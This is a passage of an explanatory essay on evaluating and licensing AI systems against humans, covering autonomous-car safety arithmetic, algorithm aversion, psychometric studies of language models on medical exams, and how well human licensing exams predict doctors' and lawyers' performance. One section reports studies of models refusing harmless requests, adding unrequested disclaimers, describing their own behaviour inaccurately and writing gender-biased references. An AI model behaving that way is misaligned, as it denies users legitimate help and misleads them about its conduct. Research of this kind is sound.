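The share of road deaths that automated cars prevent is roughly their share of the miles driven multiplied by their safety advantage. If they drive 5% of the miles and are 10% safer, they prevent 0.5% of deaths, or about 185 of the 37,000 that the United States recorded in 2016. If they drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they prevent 72%, or more than 26,000 a year. Most of the benefit of starting early therefore comes much later, once the cars are both common and very safe. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports the same pattern, with thousands of deaths prevented over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

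These figures are not forecasts. RAND explains that the model takes the user's assumptions about adoption and improvement and works out the deaths that would follow. An important assumption is that the cars improve faster once they are in wide use, because their software learns from the miles they drive. Kalra and Groves found that waiting might cost few lives if the cars improved rapidly without wide use, but considered this implausible. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a company developing automated vehicles, and said that this had no influence on the report.)

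The assumption that practice brings improvement is less safe for medical AI, because a system does not get better at renewing prescriptions merely by renewing them. Its developer has to find out what happened to the patients, retrain or adjust the system, and show that the new version is better. General-purpose models have also improved quickly without doing this job. If a better model will arrive next year anyway, there is less to gain from approving today's model early, though patients would still go a year without whatever benefits it offers.

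A more basic reply to the argument that delay causes harm is that testing is how we find out whether the system is better. An article in The Psychologist describes a research team's warning that strict transparency rules for "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" could harm society. The article is somewhat sympathetic, but points out that somebody still has to show that the algorithms are more accurate in fields such as hiring and healthcare.

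The renewal example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the AI system has an undiscovered flaw and really makes 10 serious errors per 10,000 renewals. The expected number of errors each month is then

0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 360

The doctors make 300 errors. The system is probably safer than they are, but releasing it now would do more harm on average than waiting. With A as 700 extra errors and R as 100, the earlier formula for wrong approvals gives a break-even point of a 12.5% chance of the flaw. If the chance is smaller, each month of waiting causes more errors than it prevents in that month. Waiting could still be worthwhile if the trial would catch a flaw that monitoring after release would miss.

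Regulators also have options between a closed trial and full release. Utah's supervised trial, for example, produced evidence while limiting the harm a bad system could do. No small trial will be enough to assess rare errors. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, argues that widespread deployment will be the true test of automated cars, and that overly strict standards might keep it from ever happening. The argument that delay does harm therefore supports gradual approval, with checks that continue after release, better than it supports the claim that a system has already been tested enough.

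### Judging machines more harshly

Supporters of parity sometimes suspect that demands for stricter standards come from prejudice against machines. The classic evidence is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which asked 2,367 participants across five studies to choose between a human forecaster and a statistical model that forecast better.

In one study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 of a model's predictions alongside the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in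 an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested reactions to identical mistakes more directly. They told 594 people about either an admissions officer or an algorithm that had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying the mistake was from 1 to 6. The algorithm's mistake scored 4.96 on average and the officer's 4.42, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

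The researchers also varied whether people were told that officers or algorithms normally handled applications. The gap was 0.78 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, when officers were the norm, and 0.31 points, or just under 0.3 standard deviations, when algorithms were. In this experiment and a second one about checking loudspeaker quality, describing algorithms as normal reduced the bias and sometimes removed it. For recommendations about future use, it could even produce a bias against humans. Much of the apparent hostility to machines may therefore be suspicion of anything new, and could fade as AI becomes more common. But participants were judging invented cases, and patients might react differently to a mistake in their own treatment.

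Other findings cast more doubt on a general aversion to algorithms. People are often happy to follow an algorithm's advice when they have not seen it make mistakes. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on errors that even a non-expert can confidently recognise. These errors put people off an algorithm more than equally large errors that were harder to spot, both in a numerical task and in a reasoning task with a language model. People avoided another person who made a blatant mistake in much the same way. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the reaction to algorithms may still have been somewhat stronger. One of the experiments directly replicated an influential earlier study and suggests that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion found there.

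Even a large and well-established bias against machines would not show that stricter standards are wrong. Someone afraid of flying may still be right that an airline is unsafe, and we would check its maintenance records to find out. Likewise, some people who accept the arguments from stakes and unfamiliarity also dislike machines, but that does not weaken the arguments.

A harsher reaction to a machine's error can also be reasonable. A doctor who misreads a label at the end of a long shift will probably read it correctly tomorrow, but a program that always gives the same output for the same input will misread it every time. The same mistake can therefore be stronger evidence of future errors when a program makes it than when a doctor does. This does not excuse the participants in the Dietvorst studies who saw both sets of forecasts and still rejected the more accurate one.

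The experiments do undermine the use of public discomfort as evidence that a system is dangerous. Discomfort can still have consequences that a regulator should consider. Kalra warned in RAND's article that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, even if the car involved was relatively safe, and that this might lead to the most deaths of all. For that reason, Kalra thought the right time to introduce automated cars was probably somewhere between when they are just better than the average driver and when they are nearly perfect.

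## The case for different tests for people and AI

Some researchers think that people and AI need different tests, because the same exam score can be good evidence about a person and poor evidence about a model. Supporters of stricter standards and supporters of parity both assume that a regulator can compare a doctor and an AI system on the same scale. This is straightforward if the scale is the number of serious errors each makes in the same job. But if these researchers are right about exams, it is a mistake to ask whether the AI's pass mark should be higher or equal, because until we know what a model's score of 200 means, we can't say whether requiring 210 would make anyone safer.

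### Two scores of 90%

Imagine that a graduate and a model take the same 100-question exam on prescribing.

| Kind of question | Number | Graduate's correct answers | Model's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine typed cases | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rarely used drugs | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Photographed labels | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Both then start work at a clinic where 2% of requests involve a rarely used drug and another 30% arrive as a photographed label. If they perform as they did in the exam, the graduate will get 1% of requests wrong and the model 15%. At a clinic that accepts only typed requests, the model would make no mistakes and the graduate would be the worse choice. A higher pass mark would not help, because a board that demanded 95% would reject both candidates, including the one each clinic needs. The board could report a separate score for each kind of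 question, but it would have to know which kinds to separate, and the kinds that matter for graduates may differ from those that matter for models.

Some graduates are bad at reading labels too, but one unusual graduate doesn't make an exam misleading. Problems arise when a whole group of test takers differs from another. Psychologists use the term "differential item functioning" for cases where members of two groups have the same ability but different chances of getting a particular question right. Suppose two children read equally well, but one grew up with cricket and does better on a question about a cricket match. Their answers depend on background as well as reading ability.

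Measurement invariance is the condition under which this does not happen:

P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

A test measures the same thing in two groups if, once we know a test taker's ability, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* gives the example of a reading test where students' answers depend only on how well they read, not on their cohort. The groups' average scores can still differ. If one school teaches reading better, its pupils should score higher. Similarly, models could beat doctors on every question in an exam that still measures the same thing in both.

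### Which questions are hard

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues tried to determine whether AI models are simply better than people at the same thing or whether the exam works differently for them. Their study, *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, published in JMIR Medical Education in October 2026, used the national multiple-choice exams that Spain uses to select people for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave the 839 valid questions from the January 2026 exams to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to three Claude 4.5 models, each with a neutral prompt and an expert one, for a total of 12 configurations.

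The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. On the medical exam it scored 99.5%, while the average candidate scored 65.3%. But the researchers mainly wanted to know whether the same questions were hard for people and AI. They ranked the 828 questions with complete data from easiest to hardest, once by the share of human candidates who answered correctly and once by the share of the 12 configurations that did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship.

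That looks low, but a group of brilliant human students might also produce a low figure. All 12 configurations got the same 668 of the 828 questions right, and questions that every test taker gets right can't be ranked by difficulty. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated models that were simply better than people on the same scale. They used the human results to set the difficulty of each question and gave every model the same advantage over people, just large enough to match the models' real average. The expected correlation was 0.63, and none of the 2,000 simulated results was as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that all the models, but fewer than half of the human candidates, would get right, whereas the real results contained 147.

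The models' lead over people varied from question to question more than a uniform advantage can explain. Examiners therefore can't use a total score to guess which questions a model missed nearly as well as they can for a person. If a human candidate scores 95%, they can guess fairly well, because strong candidates tend to miss the questions that weaker ones found hardest.

However, the exams didn't show the most worrying kind of difference, in which models fail at things people find easy. Whenever at least 80% of people got a question right, at least half of the models did too. The simulation also predicted this, so it isn't evidence for or against a shared scale. Models' wrong answers matched people's most common wrong answer 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected if models picked wrong options in the same proportions as people.

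The picture questions are a simpler example of how the same score can mean different things for people and AI. In the nursing and pharmacy exams, the researchers did not show the models the pictures, yet 71.2% of the models' answers to those questions were right. A correct answer from a human candidate is normally some evidence that they could read the picture, but it can't be for a model that never received it. The text of the questions may have contained enough information, or the models may have been trained on similar questions, which the study could not rule out.

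García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. They studied one year of exams and ran each configuration once, so they don't know how much the answers would vary between runs. They had only totals for the human candidates, so they couldn't formally test measurement invariance. Their simulation rules out a uniform advantage on one scale, but not every explanation that uses a single scale. For example, some questions may separate strong candidates from weak ones more sharply than others do. They also make no claim about how well the models would do clinical work. In addition, the 12 configurations came from two companies, so they are not independent test takers, although the correlation stayed between 0.31 and 0.40 when the researchers changed which configurations they included.

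A larger German study makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of one year. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, tested 13 models on questions from 24 exams, using restricted exam data and results from nearly 120,000 sittings. The correlation between how difficult text questions were for students and for models was 0.32 in the first of Germany's three state medical exams and 0.33 in the second. There were 323 questions in the second exam that at least two of the leading models got wrong, and 283 of these were not among the hardest for students. The open model GLM-5 scored 96% on all the text questions in that exam, against 75% for students, but on those 323 it scored 52% and students scored 63%. Part of that reversal is automatic, because the researchers chose questions that leading models got wrong.

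Pictures raised error rates much more for models than for students. In the first exam, Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.7% of text questions and 17.5% of picture questions wrong, while students got 28.8% and 35.7% wrong. The model did better than the students on both, but an examiner who saw only its text score would have expected it to miss about one in 140 picture questions, and it missed about one in six. Predicting the students' picture score from their text score would have produced a much smaller error.

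Other studies have found more agreement between people and models. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, the correlations between people and individual models on which questions were hard ranged from 0.50 to 0.71, and pairs of models agreed no better with each other. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, estimated the properties of college algebra questions from GPT-3.5's answers and from students' answers, and found correlations above 0.8 between the two sets of estimates. By contrast, *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT* reports no meaningful relationship on orthopaedic exam questions. Some of the variation may arise because weaker models make more mistakes, which gives researchers more to compare. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models can preserve much of the human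 order of difficulty, but that how much they preserve varies widely between subjects and tests. A licensing board would therefore have to check how well models preserve that order on its own exam.

### Testing attitudes

Boards also care about character, such as whether a doctor treats patients fairly. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure attitudes like these. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, with 17 models.

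Researchers checked the reliability of AI models' answers by changing details that should not matter. When they reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 Americans. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt also made little difference to most models. But many models changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, gave the same answer in both orders to only 19% of the statements about sexism. A person who agrees with a statement will normally agree with it whether "agree" comes first or last.

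Jung and colleagues checked the questionnaires' validity in two ways. First, they found that the scores were related to each other as psychological theory predicts. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. They then compared the scores with how the models behaved when asked to write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. None of the questionnaires predicted this behaviour well. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote references for women that emphasised their warmth and generosity.

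Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference does not. They used only one task for each attitude and compared behaviour across just 16 models, so the exact correlations are uncertain and another task might give different ones. The study is still a good warning, because all three questionnaires would have looked valid if the researchers had only compared them with each other.

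Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why a good human test can fail in this way. The makers of a psychological test choose a trait, write questions that should reflect it, try them on a sample of people, and keep the ones that vary together as the theory predicts. The meaning of a score depends on that sample. Sühr and colleagues compare giving such a test to a model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

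The researchers' worked example is a statement about being inventive, from a standard personality test. The trait of open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers among 470 people, but about 6% across 100 runs of GPT-4. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers treated 100 runs of one old model as 100 people, which they admit is disputable. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

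Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests for AI instead. They count professional exams among these human tests, and argue that publicity about models taking the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. The example illustrates a skill that bar examiners can take for granted in people, since a candidate who can apply case law rarely makes it up. It doesn't show that an exam result misled the lawyers.

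The argument is more convincing for personality tests than for exams. Nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be open-minded, but a question about an insulin dose has the same right answer whether a person or a model is taking the test. Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, as long as nobody treats the scores as measurements of human traits. A regulator could reply that it only wants to know whether the system will do the job, not to measure a trait.

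### Judging by results alone

For some jobs, that reply is enough. When software sorts parcels by postcode, misdirected parcels come back within days, and a month's work will include nearly every kind of address. The company can count the mistakes and compare them with those of its human sorters. It doesn't need to know whether the software understands geography, and measurement invariance is irrelevant because there is no exam score to interpret. This objection to separate tests also appeals to supporters of parity, whose main concern is patient safety.

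Some results of prescribing arrive late. A drug may slowly damage a patient's kidneys for months before anyone notices, and by then an AI system may have renewed the same prescription for thousands of others. Results also cover only the cases that have already come up. If a dangerous combination of drugs appears on average once in 20,000 requests, there is a 61% chance that a trial of 10,000 requests will not include it.

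To predict what will happen when that combination does appear, the regulator has to assume something about why the system succeeded before. With doctors, the regulator assumes that they renewed 10,000 prescriptions safely because they know pharmacology, which will also help them with the next case. A model may have succeeded for the same reason or a different one. To find out, the regulator has to ask what ability produced the model's results, which is the question about constructs that the objection was meant to avoid. Sühr and colleagues also warn that comparisons between models and people may not carry over from one task to another, so the regulator cannot assume that a model that beats doctors at one task will beat them at the next.

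An AI system's average success rate is not enough to predict how likely it is to succeed at a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Nobody can make an informed estimate from that score alone of the model's chance of solving a particular problem in the competition, even one known to be very easy.

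Where results from actual work are available, they should still take precedence over exam scores. A regulator could hold doctors and AI systems to the same standard for error rates at work, and use different exams to predict whether each will meet it. The exams would have no common pass mark, but the regulator could still demand stronger evidence from whichever side's exam gave it less confidence.

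### What a test for AI would contain

Such a test would have to sample behaviour, because models describe their own behaviour poorly even when the questions are designed for them. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, and the answers revealed five stable traits. The questionnaire was very reliable by the usual internal checks, but when 151 people rated the models' replies to users, the average correlation between their ratings and the models' descriptions of themselves was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40. It was slightly negative for caution, although the human raters agreed fairly well about which models were cautious.

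People should also do at least some of the marking. One of the five traits covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. On that trait, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other AI models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive, given the small number of models. But a developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought it worked for that trait.

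The questions should cover the abilities the job requires, at several levels of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues have built the most detailed system for this. They rate each task's demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and understanding what other people think. A score of 0 means the task doesn't need that ability. A model then attempts many of these tasks, and its ability on each scale is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time.

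Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2. It would probably manage a task that demands 0, 1, 3 and 1, though the total is the same. An ordinary exam score isn't enough to tell these two tasks apart.

Some of the scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring more skill, such as volume. If a test combines ten easy sums into one question, a model that gets each sum right 97% of the time will get the whole question right only 74% of the time, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it is bad at arithmetic. Another scale measures how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised the answer to a common one.

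According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the method, which the company's researchers helped develop, predicts success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure needs careful interpretation, because always predicting success would be just as accurate for a model that succeeds 88% of the time. The method did beat other ways of making the predictions, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. But it is far too inaccurate to certify an error rate of a few in 10,000, and the researchers tested it on benchmark questions, which have flaws of their own. For now, a regulator could use it to decide where a system most needs testing.

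A test for AI can also include experiments that would not work on people, because people remember earlier attempts. A tester can give a prescribing system the same request many times and change one detail each time, such as the order of the patient's drugs, the spelling of a name, or the language. The tester could also replace the photograph of a label with a blank image to see whether the system guesses or, as it should, asks for another photograph. This check would be worthwhile because the models in the Spanish study were often right without seeing the picture.

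A question can be harder for an AI system in one language than in another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on the same questions in English and in other languages, looking for differential item functioning, which occurs when a question's difficulty changes with the language even for models of equal overall ability. On average, this affected 48% of the questions in a set of mathematics problems and 32% of those in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. For the affected questions, the change in difficulty was equivalent to a shift of roughly 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. A system that passes in English would need a separate test before it renewed prescriptions for patients who write in Swahili.

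The hardest part may be deciding what counts as a separate test taker. The makers of a human exam can try out their questions on thousands of separate people. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are versions of the same few. The same question can also work differently in different models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes models that used demographic details to imitate people and filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire. Depending on which two models the researchers compared, 16 to 22 of the items related differently to the trait they were supposed to measure.

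To license an AI system, a regulator could treat one version of it, with its instructions and surrounding software, as a single candidate. That would define what the licence covers, but the test's questions might not measure the same thing in the next version. A medical exam can keep much the same design for years because next year's graduates will resemble this year's. Designers of an AI test would have to recheck it with each new generation of models, and Sühr and colleagues suspect that the models may change too quickly for the usual methods to work at all.

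## How well exams, interviews and ability tests predict professional work

Human exams change slowly, so researchers can follow candidates for years and check whether those with higher scores do better work. Their findings give a baseline for judging AI evaluations. If human exams predict good work very well, there is far less evidence of competence for an AI system that has only passed a benchmark than for a newly licensed doctor. If they predict it poorly, a regulator who wants proof that an AI evaluation predicts safe practice is asking for stronger evidence than licensing boards have for their own exams.

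### Exam scores and patients' deaths

The national exam for American doctors is the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, compared the scores of 1,744 doctors with the outcomes of 150,907 patients they treated in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2017 and 2019. The patients had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic lung disease, and 2.66% of them died in hospital.

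Some hospitals have better equipment or sicker patients than others, so the researchers used a multilevel model to separate differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals accounted for 12%. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and other illnesses, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death.

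A death rate of 2.66% means odds of 0.0266 ÷ 0.9734, or 0.0273. Multiplying by 0.94 gives odds of 0.0257, which is a death rate of about 2.50%. The higher score was therefore associated with about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.9). The average doctor in the study had 87 of these patients in three years, so the difference amounts to one death every 22 years for a single doctor, but it would add up to many deaths across a country.

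Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops the exam, ran the study. Outsiders can't repeat it, because the board controls access to the scores and the data are not public. An earlier analysis, led by John Norcini, had found nearly the same association, and USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presented it as stronger evidence that the exam tests skills essential to patient care. Both analyses used the same Pennsylvania data, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

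The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a medical education blog post, lists nine objections to the earlier analysis, most of which also apply to the later one. Two of them are that exam candidates' fees paid for the research and that modelling choices can change the result. When 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give darker-skinned players more red cards, their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The most serious objection is that the researchers attributed each patient's outcome to one doctor, although colleagues cover nights and specialists give advice. Another is that doctors with high scores get into better training programmes, so any benefit to patients may come from the training.

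Crediting patients to the wrong doctors at random usually makes a real association look weaker. But it could also create a false one if high scorers tend to work alongside better colleagues, and a multilevel model does not fully rule this out. The objection about training matters most to a board considering a higher pass mark, because higher scores might then bring no benefit, and less to a patient choosing between two doctors, because a score can be a useful sign of good care without causing it. Some confounding probably remains. In the same model, patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of death than patients of American graduates, a bigger difference than the one linked to a standard deviation of exam score.

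Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, provide better evidence on the problem of hospitals, because their analysis in effect compared doctors within the same hospital. They studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, who specialise in caring for hospital patients, and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. The exam was the one that doctors take to become certified in internal medicine. (Several of the researchers work for the board that runs it.)

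Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. The overall seven-day death rate was 3.5%, so this is roughly 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. At 30 days the relative difference was only 3.5%, but because more patients had died by then, the absolute difference was still about 3 per 1,000. This suggests that the better-scoring doctors' patients did not just die a little later, although the estimates are imprecise. Readmissions within seven days were also 9.3% lower, but readmissions within 30 days and length of stay were not associated with scores.

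Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings that supervisors gave these doctors at the end of their residency, which predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of doctors with a high overall rating had a seven-day death rate 2.7% higher than patients of those with a low one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that supervised practice shows boards what exams miss. But supervisors may have kept the worst residents from finishing, which would leave them out of the data. They may also have noticed qualities that don't affect death rates, such as kindness to frightened patients.

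Exam scores predict other exam scores much better than they predict supervisors' opinions. The 92 studies reviewed in *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* (Lombardi, Chidiac and colleagues, 2023) illustrate this. For example, Perez and Greer found correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 between scores on the second part of the USMLE and residents' later scores on written tests. Hamstra and colleagues compared the same part of the exam with supervisors' ratings of emergency medicine residents and found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.12. The exam may mainly predict who will do well on tests, so the first result alone doesn't show that it predicts who will be a good doctor. The hospital studies are valuable because they measure whether patients survive, rather than how doctors score on another test.

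### Discipline and the doctors nobody can study

Deaths are a poor measure of dishonesty or misconduct, so other researchers have looked at disciplinary records. *An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores* (2022) covers 275,392 board-certified American doctors who passed the final part of the USMLE between 2000 and 2017. Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on that part had 23% lower odds of disciplinary action by a state medical board, after the researchers adjusted for scores on the earlier parts.

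Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, linked doctors' results in five exams to sanctions by the General Medical Council, which range from a warning to removal from the medical register. British doctors take these exams after qualifying, while training to become family doctors or hospital physicians. Sanctioned doctors had scored 0.68 standard deviations lower on average. The odds of a sanction were about 12 times as high for doctors at the 2.5th percentile of exam scores as for those at the 97.5th.

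Sanctions are rare, so even a ratio of 12 does not let an exam reliably identify the dangerous doctors in advance. According to the researchers' equation for the family doctors' knowledge test, a candidate two standard deviations below average had about a 4% chance of a sanction, compared with 0.4% for a candidate two standard deviations above. A board that rejected candidates with the lower score would turn away about 23 who would not have been sanctioned during the study for each one who would. In a randomly chosen pair of one sanctioned and one unsanctioned doctor, the sanctioned doctor had the lower score 65–71% of the time, depending on the exam, compared with 50% for guessing.

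Wakeford and colleagues found no score above which higher scores stopped predicting a lower risk of sanction. Each extra standard deviation was associated with roughly the same proportional fall in the odds of a sanction, for strong candidates as well as weak ones. A board therefore can't find a natural pass mark in these results. Raising the mark would always exclude some doctors who would later be sanctioned, along with many more who would not.

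Results from family doctors' exams offer more support for testing a wider range of skills. In an analysis that included both exams, the odds ratio between very low and very high scorers was 9.3 for the clinical exam, in which actors play patients, and 3.3 for the knowledge test. The United States suspended its national clinical skills exam during the pandemic and cancelled it in 2021.

British doctors who took the knowledge test at least two years before a sanction did just as badly as those who took it after one, when stress from the investigation might have lowered their scores. Sex, ethnicity and place of training explain part of the gap in scores, but not most of it. Among doctors who were alike in all three, the gap was still about half a standard deviation.

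None of these studies can show how people who never qualified would have practised, because those people have no patient outcomes or licensing records to study. Their absence also weakens the correlations between scores and performance, because scores vary less among those who did qualify. This problem is called range restriction.

Suppose exam scores would have a correlation of 0.50 with later performance if every candidate went on to practise. If only the top half pass, the correlation among those who pass will be about 0.33. If nine out of ten pass, it will be about 0.44. Abulela and colleagues argue that their result probably understates the exam's true association with performance because doctors who never passed are missing from the data. They are probably right, but the second calculation suggests that the understatement is modest when few candidates fail for good.

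Researchers can recover some of the lost range by using candidates' first-attempt scores, which include the failing scores of people who later passed. Wakeford and colleagues did this, and also estimated scores for exams that some doctors had not taken. Such estimates assume that the missing doctors resemble the ones in the data, which nobody can check for doctors who left medicine.

Even a strong correlation would not show that exams cause better care, and Archer and colleagues found no evidence that they do. To get that evidence, a country would have to compare similar places with and without an exam, or at least with different pass marks.

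### The bar exam

Each American state sets its own pass mark for lawyers, which allows a rough comparison of this kind. Most have used a two-day exam that combines 200 multiple-choice questions with essays and performance tests, which are practical tasks such as drafting a memo from a file of documents.

The parts of the bar exam differ greatly in reliability. *Relationships Among Bar Examination Component Scores* (Case, 2008) gives reliability estimates for the February 2008 exam. Case was then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces the national parts.

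| Part of the exam | Testing time | Reliability | Time needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 6 hours | 0.90 | 6 hours |
| Six national essay questions | 3 hours | 0.67 | 13.5 hours |
| Six essay questions written by a state | 3 hours | 0.63 | 16 hours |
| Two performance tests | 3 hours | 0.46 | 33 hours |

Case calls 0.90 the industry standard for any score that decides something by itself. The last column follows from a standard formula for a test made k times as long:

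new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the present reliability, 0.67. With 27 national essay questions instead of six, k is 4.5, and the predicted reliability is 3.015 ÷ 3.345, or 0.90. On the imaginary exam with a standard deviation of 20, that increase would reduce the standard error from 11.5 points to 6.3.

The performance tests resemble legal work most closely, but their scores are the least repeatable because a candidate completes only two tasks and may happen to get two that suit them. Their scores also had the weakest correlation with the multiple-choice part, at 0.38, or 0.58 after correction for unreliability. Case takes this as a sign that performance tests and multiple-choice questions test different skills. States can include performance tests and keep the overall result reliable enough if they add the scores together and count multiple-choice questions for at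 least half. If a state required a separate pass on the written part, it would base that decision on much weaker evidence.

*Putting the Bar to the Test*, by Kwon, Gordon and colleagues, examines whether bar exam scores are related to good legal work. The study contacted 1,414 lawyers who had taken the Nevada exam between 2014 and early 2020, and 524 took part. Each lawyer named two supervisors, two peers and a judge who could assess their work. The assessors rated 26 skills on a five-point scale that gave examples of what a lawyer at each level would do.

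Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on the bar exam were rated about 4% higher by judges, 2% higher by supervisors and no higher by peers. The researchers concluded that these differences were too small to matter in practice. UC Law SF (2025), the San Francisco law school where some of them work, says that scores "bear little connection to real-world lawyering skills" and credits the research with encouraging reform of the exam in Nevada and elsewhere.

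This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers calculated the percentages by dividing the change in points by five, so 4% means 0.2 points on a scale where most ratings were near the top. No peer gave a rating below 2.5, so a fraction of a point may separate a weak lawyer from a strong one. Kwon and colleagues also report that the overall score explained no more than 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, so the correlation could be as high as 0.35 for at least one group, which would be respectable for a hiring test. The lawyers also chose their own assessors, and the different kinds of assessor agreed only modestly. Both problems could hide a real association. But the researchers are right that an exam that affects people's careers this much should have better evidence behind it.

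They also describe an experiment in which Foster gave a simulated multiple-choice exam to 16 successful practising lawyers. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got fewer questions right. The lawyers had not revised and had nothing to gain from a good score, but the result suggests that the exam tests much knowledge that lawyers can later do without.

Evidence on discipline is mixed. In a study of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers, Kinsler found that those who passed the bar exam on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. Anderson and Muller concluded that a lower pass mark in California would lead to noticeably more discipline. However, Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* compared states between 2013 and 2018 and found no evidence that higher pass marks reduce misconduct.

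These findings can all be true, because individual scores may be related to misconduct even if small differences between states' pass marks have no visible effect. Until 2023, pass marks in the states that shared a uniform exam ranged only from 260 to 280 out of 400. States also police lawyers very differently. In 2019, Alabama and Iowa disciplined about 1 lawyer in 100, ten times the rate in Alaska and Rhode Island. Differences that large could easily hide a modest benefit from a stricter pass mark. Discipline is also a poor measure of skill, since only about one American lawyer in 400 faces it in a year and it doesn't capture differences in skill among the rest.

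### Interviews and ability tests

Compared with licensing boards, employers have spent longer studying how well tests predict job performance, and have covered many more jobs. They usually correlate applicants' or employees' test results with supervisors' ratings of their work. Psychologists then combine many of these studies in a meta-analysis.

The interview is one of the most studied methods of predicting job performance. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an overall impression.

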